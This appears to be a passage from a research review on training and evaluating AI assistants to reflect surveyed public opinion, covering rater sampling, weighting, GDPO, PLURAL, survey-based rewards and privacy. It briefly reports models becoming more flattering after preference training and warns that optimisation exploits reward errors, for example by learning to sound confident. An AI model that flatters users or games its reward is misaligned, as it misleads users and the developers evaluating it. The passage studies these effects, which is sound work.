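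Sana and colleagues tried to correct a skewed pool of raters after it had been recruited. They used sortition, the method that organisers of citizens' assemblies use to pick members by lottery while meeting quotas for the population. They drew from 1,394 PRISM raters and set quotas to match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could meet the quotas had 145 members.

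They trained one model on the ratings of a single panel S drawn by the lottery, with the loss

L_hard = (1/k) Σ_{i∈S} L_i,

where k is the panel size and L_i is the average loss on rater i's comparisons. Another model learned from all the raters, each weighted by the probability π_i that the lottery would select them:

L_soft = (1/k) Σ_i π_i L_i.

The soft loss is the hard loss averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw. A rater whose traits are rare in the pool but common in the country has a high π_i and so gets more weight.

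To judge the models, Sana and colleagues used 75 principles that an earlier project had collected from about 1,000 broadly representative US adults. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the hard panel's version beat the version trained on the whole pool in 61.8% of comparisons, and the soft version did so in 52.0%.

If representativeness explained the gains, the two versions should have improved by similar amounts, because both aim at the same population. The hard panel used only a tenth of the data and repeated it to fill the same number of training steps. Sana and colleagues got the same ranking with shorter training, so the repetition probably isn't the whole explanation. But they drew only one panel for their main results, and it may have been a lucky draw. The soft version's small gain is a safer guide to what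 reweighting achieves. Even some of that gain may come from another change, because the soft version also stops people who made many comparisons from counting for more than people who made few.

Only 56 of the panel's 145 members had taken part in PRISM as US participants, and another 27 came from the UK study. Even so, the model trained on the panel beat one trained on PRISM's actual US sample in 57.6% of comparisons on principles written by Americans. Demographic balance is unlikely to explain this result, because a Briton of the right age, religion and education seems a poor substitute for an American on many political questions.

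*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu et al., 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later for blind conversations with four models. A model trained on everyone's pooled ratings did almost as well as one that had learned each person's own preferences, and both beat a standard Llama model. This is encouraging for serving a varied public with one assistant, but the study had no model trained on a narrow pool of raters, so it doesn't show how much the variety of raters contributed. The study also used GPT-4o to simulate each participant. The simulated participants ranked the models in roughly the right order, but they predicted individual judgments far less well than people's own repeated judgments did.

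These studies show that the choice of raters affects the model, usually by a few percentage points. Nobody has yet shown a large gain that clearly comes from matching the raters to the population.

### What a national survey leaves out

A weighted survey is a much better sample than a crowdwork pool, but it also misses people. *ALPHA* (Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) notes that response rates for public opinion surveys have been falling steadily. Pew's is only 3%.

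Weighting can even increase a survey's error if the people who don't answer hold different opinions from those who do. Suppose 3% of a group responds, and 60% of respondents favour a rule but only 40% of the others do. True support in the group is 40.6%, but the survey reports 60%. If the group is also underrepresented and the pollster doubles its weight, the incorrect 60% counts twice as much. Real gaps are probably much smaller, but a pollster can't measure them from the survey alone.

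Pew invites people from an address file that leaves out an estimated 2% to 10% of the population, including people with no fixed address. Weighting can't add these people because it only changes how much each collected answer counts. Pew also surveys only adults, though teenagers use assistants too. A Prolific pool leaves out far more people, and it has no response rate or coverage figure to report because it isn't drawn from a list.

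Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose learning opinions from behaviour instead. They used data on who saw 1.5 million advertisements on Facebook and Meta's other platforms, adjusted for the size of each group. Regions with similar advertising patterns tended to have similar opinions in Pew surveys (a correlation of 0.87), as did groups defined by age and gender (0.65). This method doesn't rely on people agreeing to answer questions, but it misses people who don't use those platforms, and the advertisements people see depend partly on advertisers' targeting.

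### Adding groups together

SubPOP and similar models predict one group at a time, so a developer who wants a national figure has to combine the groups. If they divide the population without overlaps or gaps, the rule is a weighted average:

P(y | x) = Σ_g w_g P(y | x, g),

where w_g is the share of the population that belongs to group g. Pew's marijuana results give an example. Full legalisation has the support of 38% of conservative Republicans and 54% of moderate and liberal ones. If conservatives make up about 62.5% of Republicans, the formula gives 0.625 × 38 + 0.375 × 54 = 44%, which is the figure Pew reports for the whole party.

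The formula fails when groups overlap. Take a country where 20% of people are over 65, and suppose that 30% of them support a rule while 60% of younger people do. National support is 54%. Suppose also that men and women each make up half of the population and have the same ages and opinions. A developer who combines men, women and people over 65 has weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. These sum to 1.2, and dividing by the total gives

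(0.5 × 54 + 0.5 × 54 + 0.2 × 30) / 1.2 = 50%.

The estimate is too low because every person over 65 counts twice. SubPOP's groups overlap in the same way, since everyone in its regional groups also has a level of education and most have an ideology. A developer could avoid the overlap by using a single trait, such as education, but SubPOP's training data don't cover every level of education.

A better solution is to divide people by several traits at once, into groups such as Republican women under 30 with a degree. But the groups soon become tiny. Five age bands, four levels of education, three political affiliations and two sexes make 120 groups. Pew's 8,512 respondents would average 71 in each, which gives a margin of error of nearly 12 points even in a simple random sample. Wu and Bodhwani suggest partial pooling, which pulls the estimates for small groups towards those for larger ones,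 as long as researchers state its assumptions.

*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides a country into such groups without any survey results. A language model picks which of education, religion and ethnicity matter for a question, and the method always adds age and gender. It then writes several viewpoints for each group, predicts how someone with each viewpoint would answer, and averages the predictions. The weights come from public statistics, only some of which are census data. Age and gender come from the CIA World Factbook, education from the OECD, religion from the Factbook by way of Wikipedia, and ethnicity from Wikipedia pages that draw on the Factbook and national censuses.

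These sources give the share of people with each trait but rarely the share with a particular combination. Wu and colleagues therefore multiply:

w_i ∝ P(trait 1) × P(trait 2) × … × P(trait m).

If 20% of people are over 65 and 40% have a degree, the method multiplies the two shares and gives graduates over 65 a weight of 8%. This is right only if people over 65 are as likely as everyone else to have a degree, which isn't true in many countries. The method also uses a language model to identify implausible groups, removes them, and rescales the remaining weights.

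The paper's worked example, for Belgium, shows how badly this step can go wrong. It includes working-age Christians and non-religious people at every level of education, but Muslims only at the two lower levels, and no Muslims over 65. The filter cut Muslims from about 6% of the population to 2.5%, going by the weights Wu and colleagues print. They do warn that it can exclude real minority groups.

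They also compared ways of combining the groups, and counting every group equally did slightly better overall than weighting groups by population. In the Belgian example, equal weighting gives each of the 29 remaining groups 3.4% of the total. The share of the largest group, Christian men of working age with higher education, falls from 11.7%, and the share of the smallest rises from less than 0.02%. Equal weighting doesn't represent Belgians in any ordinary sense, and splitting one group into two would nearly double its influence. Wu and colleagues found that predictions tended to be worse for groups with larger population weights, so equal weighting probably helps by limiting the influence of the worst predictions. If the predictions and the population weights were both exact, the population-weighted average would be exact too.

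A correct total doesn't show that the groups are correct. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size that choose between A and B. In one group 80% prefer A, and in the other 20% do. A model predicts these figures the wrong way round:

| | Group 1 prefers A | Group 2 prefers A | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Model | 20% | 80% | 50% |

The total variation distance is 0 for the whole population but 0.6 for each group, so a developer who used this model to answer questions about either group would misrepresent it. Only testing each group separately would catch this error, and a model that passed could still get the correlations between a person's answers wrong. Wu and colleagues tested their own method this way, using individual survey records. The average Jensen–Shannon distance was 0.21 for whole countries and 0.27 for the groups within them, so the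 national figures hid some error, though far less than in the invented example.

### One split, several kinds of assistant

Suppose a stand-in predicts that 55% of the public would choose answer A to a question, 35% B and 10% C. An assistant could use this prediction in at least four ways, each of which would fail differently if the true split were 44% A, 46% B and 10% C.

| Rule | Over 100 conversations | If the true split is 44/46/10 |
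| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority choice | Gives A every time | Every user gets the less popular answer |
| Proportional sampling | Gives A about 55 times, B 35 and C 10 | A comes up about 11 times too often |
| Reporting the shares | States all three percentages every time | Two percentages are off by 11 points |
| Covering the range | Presents A, B and C every time, without percentages | Nothing changes |

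An error of this size is quite likely. It is a Wasserstein distance of 0.055 when the answers are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and the best SubPOP model was off by 0.094 on average. This makes it risky to use a stand-in to find the majority choice on a closely divided question. A stand-in can also miss a minority answer. If it predicts 60/40/0 for A, B and C when the true split is 55/35/10, the majority choice is still A, but an assistant that relies on the prediction to cover the range of answers will leave out C.

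Proportional sampling sounds like the most representative rule, but it gives fewer people the answer they agree with. Under majority choice, 55% of users hear their own opinion. Under proportional sampling, the chance that a user and the assistant agree is

0.55² + 0.35² + 0.10² = 0.435.

In return, people who favour C hear their view a tenth of the time instead of never. That might be worth the loss in a tool that drafts many opinions for a debate, but someone who asks a single question gets one answer at random and learns nothing about the others.

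Voting theory offers further rules, and they can disagree even about a small group. In the earlier example of five people and three colours, standard preference training favours red as a compromise, although three people like blue best and only two like red best. Blue is the Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other option in a head-to-head vote. An assistant that followed first choices in proportion would pick blue 60% of the time and red 40%. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, developed a training method that aims at proportionality, with a setting that moves it gradually towards the Condorcet winner. The method uses raters' pairwise choices to estimate how their opinions divide, so it doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. But it can only be proportional to the raters it has, so a skewed pool would still skew the result.

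Survey data can't settle which rule to use. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on it, and they ask researchers to say when they deliberately depart from the measured distribution. PRISM suggests one reason to avoid any rule that gives everyone the same answer. Even the most popular model in the US sample was people's first choice only 45% of the time when they saw it next to three others picked at random.

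### Objections to answering in proportion

The most obvious objection is that a proportional assistant would repeat common but harmful opinions. Sorensen and colleagues reply that a developer could first limit the assistant to reasonable answers. Excluding B would change the 55/35/10 split to about 85% A and 15% C. But somebody has to decide that B is unreasonable, and they can't do so from the survey, because many people hold that view. On the most sensitive questions, the assistant's behaviour would therefore depend on the developer's judgment as much as on public opinion.

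The window also wouldn't catch preferences that cause harm only as their effects accumulate. In *PRISM-X*, fine-tuning on people's ratings made the models more flattering and more inclined to form a relationship with the user, and participants preferred these models to the standard one. Each response may look reasonable by itself, but Kirk and colleagues worry about the long-term effects. Even a perfectly representative set of raters could reward the same behavior.

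Proportional answers make even less sense for questions of fact. If one person in ten thinks that the Sun goes round the Earth, an assistant shouldn't tell one user in ten that it does. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, illustrate the general problem with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Someone who wants to predict the next toss should always hear "heads", which is right 60% of the time, whereas an answer sampled in proportion to the odds is right only 52% of the time. Someone who wants to know the odds should hear "60%", but a sampled answer would be just "heads" or "tails". Wagner and Abend recommend that the model state the probabilities in its answer.

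If 10% of people believe something false, an assistant can report this and add that they are mistaken. Another option is to reserve proportional answers for questions with no correct answer. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with it. But many practical questions mix facts with values. Wu and colleagues give the example of vaccination, where attitudes differ between populations even when the medical evidence is clear. A health service might want to know how opinion divides so that it can address people's doubts, but it wouldn't want an assistant to voice those doubts at random.

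A global product has no obvious reference population, as Sorensen and colleagues point out. On the earlier question about democracy and the economy, 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose a strong economy. Suppose an assistant serves only these two countries. If each country counts equally, 62% of the combined public prefers a strong economy. If each person counts equally, the figure is about 54%, because the United States has more than twice as many people. If each user counts equally and nine in ten are American, the figure falls to 45%, and the majority favours democracy. All three weightings are defensible, and each would be called representative.

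Wu and Bodhwani recommend that developers name the population and date of the survey they rely on, the date because majorities change. This discloses the choice of population but doesn't tell developers which one to choose. A developer could instead use the distribution for each user's own country, but this works only where good surveys exist, and it lets each national majority dominate its own minorities. Reporting the shares country by country avoids a single reference population but makes the answer longer. It still requires survey figures, and Sorensen and colleagues note that it isn't clear any exist for many open-ended requests.

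## Training an assistant on survey-derived opinion

Once a developer has chosen a reference population and a rule for handling disagreement, they can build survey opinion into the assistant in at least four ways.

| Route | What goes in | What the developer optimises | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching distributions | Questions and the share of people who gave each answer | The gap between those shares and the assistant's probabilities | An assistant that picks each answer about as often as people do |
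| Preference data | Individual respondents' answers, rewritten as conversations | The assistant's preference for responses that agree with the respondent | An assistant whose advice leans towards one population's values |
| Consulting group models | A question, and comments on it from models of several groups | Nothing in the assistant itself | A response that summarises, selects or averages the comments |
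| Survey-based reward | Draft responses and predictions of public opinion | The predicted support for each response | An assistant that favours responses with high predicted support |

### Matching answer distributions

The most direct method is to train the assistant much like a survey-trained opinion model, but without naming a group, so that its own answers are distributed like the public's. Jo (2026) tried this in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, using OpinionQA and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. One question asks what priority the US government should give to increasing spending on education. Among the public, 53.8% answered "a top priority", 34.0% an important but not a top priority, 8.2% a lower priority, and 3.9% that it should not be done at all. Training reduces the cross-entropy between these shares and the model's probabilities, a loss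 with the same optimum as SubPOP's.

The original model's average Wasserstein distance from the public was 0.22 over the whole dataset. After training on 70% of the questions, it was 0.13 on questions the model had not seen. Part of the original error was overconfidence. Jo adjusted the original model's temperature, a setting that spreads out or concentrates its probabilities without changing which answer is most likely. Using a single temperature for every question reduced the distance to 0.17, about half the reduction from training.

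Learning to spread probability more evenly across answers may also explain why training on one topic helped with others. Jo trained separate models on topics such as religion, technology and COVID-19, and nearly all of them improved on nearly every other topic. The gains were largest between related topics, such as from politics to trust in institutions. But a model that spreads its probability more evenly would improve on almost any survey question, even if it had learned nothing about how opinions on different topics are connected.

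After the training, the model was less accurate on almost all the subjects that Jo reports from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Jo suspects that training on answer letters made the model worse at matching letters to their meanings in other tests.

Users rarely ask an assistant to choose between A, B, C and D, so its behaviour in conversation matters more than its survey answers. Jo asked the original and trained models eight open questions, 100 times each, including what they thought of the death penalty and universal healthcare. Although training had moved the model's survey answers towards the public's, Jo saw no difference between the two models' answers to the open questions. This was an informal check on a very small model, but it suggests that developers can't assume an improvement on survey questions will carry over to conversation.

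Jo's other model did get worse at conversation. It was trained on answers from the quiz show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people give short answers to questions such as what people read besides books (49 said magazines and 43 newspapers). On new questions, its total variation distance from the human answers averaged 0.67, 7 points better than the original model's. But when asked for a joke, it consistently gave only the set-up, and it left about one in three stories unfinished. It probably learned to stop early because the training answers were only a few words long. Its general knowledge improved, so the side effects seem to depend heavily on the form of the training data.

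Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO) tries to carry the distribution over into full responses. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, split the process into two steps. The model first picks a belief b, which here is one of the survey answers, and then writes a response y that expresses it:

p(y | x) = Σ_b p(b | x) p(y | b, x).

Yao and colleagues took questions from GlobalOpinionQA that people in the United States, Pakistan or South Africa had answered. They had GPT-3.5 rephrase each question as something a user might ask and write a response for the belief expressed by each answer option. One part of the training loss fits the model's probabilities for these beliefs to the country's answer distribution. The other part is the usual DPO loss on pairs of responses, but conditioned on a belief.

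Seeing the belief removes a conflict in the data. Suppose that 56% of people think the European Union is doing a somewhat good job on climate change and 8% think it is doing a very bad job. Ordinary DPO receives some pairs in which praise is the better response and others in which criticism is, with nothing to explain the difference. These pairs pull against each other, and the majority wins. In GDPO, praise is better for someone who believes the EU is doing well and criticism is better for someone who believes the opposite, so both can be true. Yao and colleagues measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between each country's answers and the beliefs chosen by Pythia-2.8B, the larger of their two models:

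| Training method | United States | Pakistan | South Africa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on example responses | 0.122 | 0.126 | 0.137 |
| The same, followed by DPO | 0.352 | 0.328 | 0.386 |
| The same, followed by GDPO | 0.068 | 0.083 | 0.087 |

DPO nearly tripled the distance, which fits preference training's tendency to amplify majorities. GDPO cut it by a third or more. However, these figures describe the belief the model generates before its response. By GPT-4o's ratings, only 57% to 59% of the responses themselves contained that belief, so a user who read only the response would see opinions that match the survey less closely than the table suggests. GDPO also needs a separate model for each group, and the two models tested were small and old even in 2024.

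### Whether survey training changes behaviour

Jo's null result in conversation raises the question of whether training on survey-style answers can change what a model does elsewhere. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, using three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote 594 statements expressing ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security, achievement and conformity, and had each model rate from 1 to 6 how much each statement motivated it. They then trained a separate copy of the model for each value, using no human answers, only the model's own ratings with all those for that value changed to 1 and the rest unchanged.

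On new statements, ratings for the chosen value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average, while ratings for the other values moved by 0.2 to 0.6. Nie and colleagues then gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In one, a person who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a friend a large sum. A model that gives less weight to security should be more likely to blame the writer. GPT-4o labelled each post with the value at stake and the verdict that a model should lean towards if it gives that value less weight. Two people checked a sample and found most of the labels reasonable.

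The score rises by 2 for every percentage point of probability that moves from the opposite verdict to the expected one. The average gain was 5.1 for Falcon3, 10.6 for Llama 3.1 and 18.5 for Qwen3, so even the most responsive model moved the equivalent of about nine percentage points. DPO on the same statements, paired with opposing ones, produced almost no gain, and for Llama it moved the verdicts away from the expected ones. Raising a value's ratings to 6 had much less effect than lowering them, probably because the models already rated most values highly.

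Lowering conformity failed in all three models, although their ratings for it had dropped as intended. Nie and colleagues noticed that three quarters of the conformity statements used words such as "follow", "obey" and "rules", while statements for most other values more often described actively doing something. When they rewrote the conformity statements in more active terms, the average effect turned positive in every model. Rewriting the statements for universalism, or concern for all people and nature, in less active terms turned Qwen's gain of 14.6 into a loss of 11.8. A developer who uses an existing survey cannot change its wording, so some values may carry over to the assistant's behaviour while others don't, for reasons that have little to do with how strongly people hold them.

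The experiment shows that training a model on ratings can change more than its ratings, but it shifted the ratings much further than real opinion data would. It set every rating for a value to 1, while fitting a model to a national average might move a typical rating by a point or less. Nie and colleagues also had the models choose from fixed verdicts and didn't test open-ended advice, where Jo saw no change.

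### Turning survey answers into preference data

If training on survey questions mostly changes answers to survey questions, one remedy is to rewrite the survey as conversations before training. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) did this with the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey and the European Values Study and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries.

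The researchers first sorted the survey into 59 groups of related questions and kept the 41 they considered prescriptive, meaning about how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing, such as whether children should be obedient. They left out factual beliefs, such as whether elections are fair, and personal practices, such as how often someone attends religious services, because these don't tell an assistant what to recommend. The distinction was not always clear, and two researchers who sorted the groups independently agreed on about 80% of them. The researchers kept any group that either of the two had marked as prescriptive, which gave 35, and added six more on review.

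Agarwal and colleagues next drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching the national mix of sex, age and education. For each person and each group of questions, a language model wrote five triplets, each with a user's request, a response the person should prefer and one they should like less. The researchers report about 500,000 triplets, although five for each of 2,000 people and 41 question groups would come to 410,000.

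One of the respondents is a Brazilian woman in her fifties with a lower secondary education, who lives in a city of 100,000 to 500,000 people. Agarwal and colleagues don't print the survey answer behind her triplet, but the question was probably whether she had joined, might join or would never join an unofficial strike. The path from her answer to the training data goes as follows:

1. The language model receives her demographic profile, the questions and her answers, with instructions to invent a specific, realistic situation and to take sides.
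2. It writes a request from a factory worker whose colleagues plan an unofficial strike over safety. There have been two accidents that month, and the worker fears losing the job.
3. It writes a short preferred response, against joining the strike, and a short dispreferred one in favour of it.
4. A further prompt expands each into a full, convincing answer that keeps the same position. The preferred one warns of dismissal and stress at home, and recommends reporting the hazards to the company or a government agency. The other argues that management can't fire everyone.

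DPO then trains the assistant to favour the first answer over the second.

Most of what the assistant learns from this triplet did not come from the respondent. She may avoid strikes because she fears dismissal, because she thinks they are wrong, or because she has never had a job where one was likely. The language model supplied a reason and generated several paragraphs supporting it. The triplet also rests on the assumption that a person who wouldn't join a strike would want an assistant to advise others against it, when she might prefer one that set out the risks on both sides. Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 triplets by hand and found that 98% were faithful to the survey question and the direction of the answer. This is reassuring about the position each response takes but provides little evidence that the reasons match the respondent's own.

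Converting the survey answers into triplets preserved a good deal of information. A simple classifier could tell which of five countries a respondent came from 89% of the time using the survey answers and 78% of the time using the triplets, compared with 20% by guessing. The survey answers also added information about a country that the language model couldn't supply on its own. For India, Agarwal and colleagues made a comparison dataset from invented Indian personas, without survey answers. Training on about 5,000 triplets from the personas reduced the model's error by 7.0%, while training on about the same number from the survey answers reduced it by 18.1%.

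They measured this error with GLOBE, a separate study that scored 62 societies on nine cultural dimensions, such as assertiveness and planning for the future. The model responds to 100 everyday dilemmas for each dimension, GPT-5 Mini scores the responses from 1 to 7, and the error is the average distance from the country's scores:

MAE = (1/9) Σ_d |model's mean score on d − country's score on d|.

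Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. Compared with the unmodified model, training reduced the error by 15.7% for Japan to 27.7% for India, while telling the model the user's country reduced it by only 1.4% to 6.3%. For India, the error fell from 1.304 to 0.943, so the model was still almost a full point away on a seven-point scale. The gains were smaller with other models, such as 6% to 7% for Brazil with two versions of Qwen 2.5. GLOBE's scores come from middle managers, who may not share the values of their country as a whole.

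Agarwal and colleagues also recruited 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan. Some compared the survey-trained model with the unmodified one, and they picked the survey-trained model's response as more typical of their country 66% of the time. The figure was 72% in India and 71% in Japan, but only 58% in Brazil, where the preference could have been chance. The other evaluators, in India and Brazil, compared the survey-trained model with one trained on Community Alignment, a large set of preferences collected from people in five countries. Indian evaluators favoured the survey-trained model 62% of the time, and Brazilian evaluators 52%.

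These judgments can't show that people would rather use the survey-trained model. The researchers mainly asked which response was more typical of values commonly held in the country, and a person can recognise a common value without sharing it. One Japanese evaluator said that Japanese society stresses harmony but that they personally cared more about individual expression. The researchers also asked which response better matched the evaluators' own values, but left those answers out of their results because the sample was too small to represent a population.

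The evaluators also saw only the 36 of the 900 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most. This makes sense for testing whether people can see a difference, but 66% is probably higher than it would be for ordinary requests. The evaluators were not typical of their countries either. Of the 68 in India, 53 were men and 52 were under 30.

The country models also differed from each other much less than the countries did. On the GLOBE scale, the average distance was 0.494 between two countries' profiles and 0.089, or 18% as much, between two trained models. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone, without DPO, preserved 23% of the variation after one pass through the data and 30% after two. So the triplets contain more of the variation between countries than DPO preserved.

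Training may also lose some of the disagreement within each country. The 100 respondents disagree with one another, and Agarwal and colleagues found that the respondents' triplets reflect this. But DPO trains one model on all of them, and the GDPO results suggest that this model will tend to favor the majority's opinions. The invented details in each request might reduce the conflict between triplets, because the training data rarely includes two respondents' answers to the same situation. Agarwal and colleagues compared the trained models only with national averages, so it is unknown how much disagreement is lost.

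Matching survey opinion more closely is not always desirable. If a respondent said that bribery can be justified, or that men have more right to a job than women, the method generates an assistant response arguing for that view. Agarwal and colleagues did this deliberately and left others to decide how such data should be used. On gender equality, the trained models barely moved towards their countries' scores, perhaps because earlier safety training limited the change.

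### Consulting models of groups at answer time

A developer can also leave the assistant unchanged and have it consult models of different groups for each question. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) built such a system in *Modular Pluralism*, using six "community" models. They started each with the same 7-billion-parameter model and trained it on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news outlets or Reddit, without using survey data.

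When a user asks a question, each community model writes a comment, and the main model uses the comments in one of three ways. For Overton pluralism, it summarises them in a single response. For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best reflects the perspective the user asked for and bases its response on that. For distributional pluralism, it produces an answer distribution from each comment separately, and the system averages these distributions, weighting each community by its share of the population.

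Opinion surveys were used only to test the system. On GlobalOpinionQA, it reduced the Jensen–Shannon distance from national opinion by an average of 14.9%. With ChatGPT as the main model, the distance fell from 0.435 to 0.316. The improvement was largest for the United States, at 25.8%, and smallest for Nigeria, at 9.3%, as one might expect of models trained on mostly American news sites and forums. Adding a seventh model trained on descriptions of African or Asian culture reduced the distance for countries on that continent by another 5% to 7%.

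This approach appeals to developers because it requires no retraining. The main model can be a commercial one whose parameters are secret, and developers can later add a model for a community that the system represents badly. But every question requires responses from several models, and much of what the community models write is lost. Only about half of their comments appeared in the final summary, and about a third of the summary's sentences came from none of them. If the missing comments include the views of small groups, consulting models of those groups has achieved little.

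The weights are also a problem, because there are official figures for how many Americans are registered Democrats but not for how many think like a left-leaning Reddit forum. In the SubPOP tests, Modular Pluralism predicted the opinions of US groups less accurately than a uniform guess, which suggests that text written by a community is a poor guide to how the wider group answers surveys. Survey-trained models would fit the distributional mode better, because they predict the share of each answer within groups of known size, and those predictions could go straight into the average. They would be less useful for the other two modes, which need arguments to summarise or select, because they supply only percentages.

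### Using predicted opinion as a reward

The remaining route replaces the human raters in preference training with a survey-trained model, and scores each response by the support the model predicts for it. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, proposed a component that could do this. It uses a few of a group's answers to other survey questions to predict how the group will divide on a new one. They describe it as a "drop-in replacement for a reward or preference function". It matched opinion better than the strongest alternatives they tried, by 7.1% for 22 US groups and 8.4% for 14 countries. But they tested it on multiple-choice questions, because judging open-ended responses often requires expensive human labels. The results show that the component can predict survey answers, which is only part of what a reward for an assistant has to do.

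To see what else it would need, suppose a developer writes the reward for response y to question x as

R(x, y) = Σ_a P_S(a | x) q(a | x, y).

P_S(a | x) is the share of the reference population that the stand-in predicts would choose option a, after weighting the groups. The other factor, q(a | x, y), is the probability that response y expresses option a. The developer would need another model to estimate it. If the stand-in predicted Pew's marijuana results exactly, a response in favour of full legalisation would score 0.55, one in favour of medical use 0.33 and one in favour of prohibition 0.11.

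With the usual penalty of strength β for diverging from the starting model π_0, the best possible assistant is

π(y | x) ∝ π_0(y | x) exp[R(x, y) / β].

If the starting model is equally likely to give each of the three positions and β is 0.1, the trained assistant answers full legalisation 89% of the time, medical use 10% and prohibition 1%. With β at 0.01, it almost always answers full legalisation. So even when the reward is based on perfectly accurate shares, the assistant overrepresents the majority position. To get answers in proportion to the survey shares, the developer would have to reward β log P_S(a | x) instead, which cancels the exponential and returns the 55/33/11 split.

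A balanced response scores poorly under the original reward. If an assistant sets out all three positions evenly, q is one third for each, and the reward is (0.55 + 0.33 + 0.11) / 3 = 0.33. Unqualified support for full legalisation scores 0.55, so training would teach the assistant to stop presenting the range of views. A developer who wants Overton pluralism needs a different reward, such as one that counts how many of the positions with at least 10% support the response covers.

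More basically, all of these rewards rely on survey respondents who chose a short option from a list and never saw the assistant's responses. A person who wants marijuana legal for medical use only might still prefer a careful, accurate response that argues for full legalisation to a careless one that agrees with them. The survey doesn't measure accuracy, tone, length or whether the user wanted an opinion at all. Human raters who compare two full responses take these things into account, even if they are the wrong people to ask. A reward built from survey options would need separate scores for everything else that makes a response good, and the developer would have to decide how to weigh agreement with the public against those scores.

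Optimisation also makes errors in the reward more harmful. Suppose the assistant drafts 16 responses, each of which half the public would support, and the stand-in's estimates are off by random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The draft with the highest estimate will appear to have about 59% support on average, although it is no more popular than the rest. If the errors are systematic, training will reinforce whatever inflates the estimates. For example, if the model that estimates q overestimates agreement with confidently worded responses, the assistant will learn to sound confident. A stand-in that is accurate enough to describe public opinion may therefore be a poor target for training, because training favours the responses whose support the stand-in most overestimates.

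Rewards based on other kinds of public approval have had similar problems. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained to predict which responses real users would mark with a "Love" reaction. The model became biased against safe responses, and removing unsafe examples with a simple filter helped only a little. The developers combined it with two other reward models, one that rewarded helpfulness and one that penalised harmful responses. Survey data wouldn't necessarily produce the same bias, since respondents aren't reacting to an assistant that has refused them something. But a developer who used predicted opinion as a reward would probably need similar safeguards.

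The penalty β limits both the damage and the benefit. During training, the developer could also have people from the reference population judge a sample of responses, then compare their verdicts with the predicted ones to see when the two start to diverge. This would bring back some of the cost that the stand-in was supposed to save.

### Respondents' privacy and consent

The privacy risk to survey respondents depends on what data the developer trains on. SubPOP and GDPO use only the share of a group that gave each answer, not individual records. PLURAL uses individual records that list each person's sex, age band, education and city size alongside their answers about religion, politics and family. The records don't include names, but someone who already knew a few facts about a respondent might be able to identify them.

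Even group averages can leak information. In *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, Qi, Wang and Wang (2026) trained a model on regional average answers from the World Values Survey. They found that an attacker with access to the model's parameters could often tell which region a given record came from. The attack didn't identify individuals, but it could still matter to someone whose region, combined with their answers, reveals a minority religion or an unpopular political view.

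Qi and colleagues then tried to limit such leaks with differential privacy, which adds randomness so that the trained model depends very little on any one item of data. Their version protects the answer labels. If D and D′ are two datasets that differ in a single label, a training method M satisfies the condition when, for every set O of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ O].

A smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 1, changing one label can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, but with ε = 5 it can make an outcome up to 148 times as likely. The method that worked best, randomised response, replaces some labels with a random alternative before training. For a question with K options, it keeps the true label with probability e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1). With four options, it keeps the true label 48% of the time at ε = 1 and 98% at ε = 5.

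On GlobalOpinionQA, training without privacy protection reduced the total variation distance between model and human answers from 0.372 to 0.182. With ε = 5 the distance was 0.189, and with ε = 1 it was 0.293, so strong protection eliminated more than half of the improvement. In the main experiment, on the World Values Survey, randomised response did as well as unprotected training, but its best result came at ε = 16, where it changes almost no labels and so provides almost no privacy.

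The privacy guarantee also covers only one label at a time. Qi and colleagues note that the effective ε for a person with n records is n times as large, so someone who answered 94 questions at ε = 1 would have a total ε of 94, which guarantees almost no privacy. The actual risk to that person is lower because each label in the main experiment was a median over many people, and one person's answer rarely changes a median. A dataset built from single respondents would not have this protection.

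It remains unclear whether respondents agreed to this use. Someone who tells an interviewer what they think about strikes or religion may be glad to inform social research but object to a company's assistant using the answer to advise strangers. This objection is weaker for published totals, which anyone can already read and quote, than for PLURAL's method, which attributes reasons to a particular respondent that they didn't give. Removing names doesn't resolve the objection, and respondents have no simple way to withdraw once training is over. Pollsters who expect their data to be used to train assistants could ask for permission at recruitment, but refusals would add to the nonresponse that already weakens surveys.

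## Measuring an assistant against predicted public opinion

A developer can also use a stand-in only to test an assistant. The developer asks the assistant many survey questions and scores it by the average distance between its answer distributions and those the stand-in predicts. Santurkar and colleagues used real poll results for this comparison, so they were limited to questions Pew had asked. A stand-in can also predict answers to questions nobody has polled, such as whether an assistant should discourage a user from a risky investment, and the developer can easily repeat the test for each new version.

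An error in the opinion model does less harm in measurement than in a training reward, because the assistant isn't trained towards the error. It still limits what the developer can learn from the score.

### How far off the score can be

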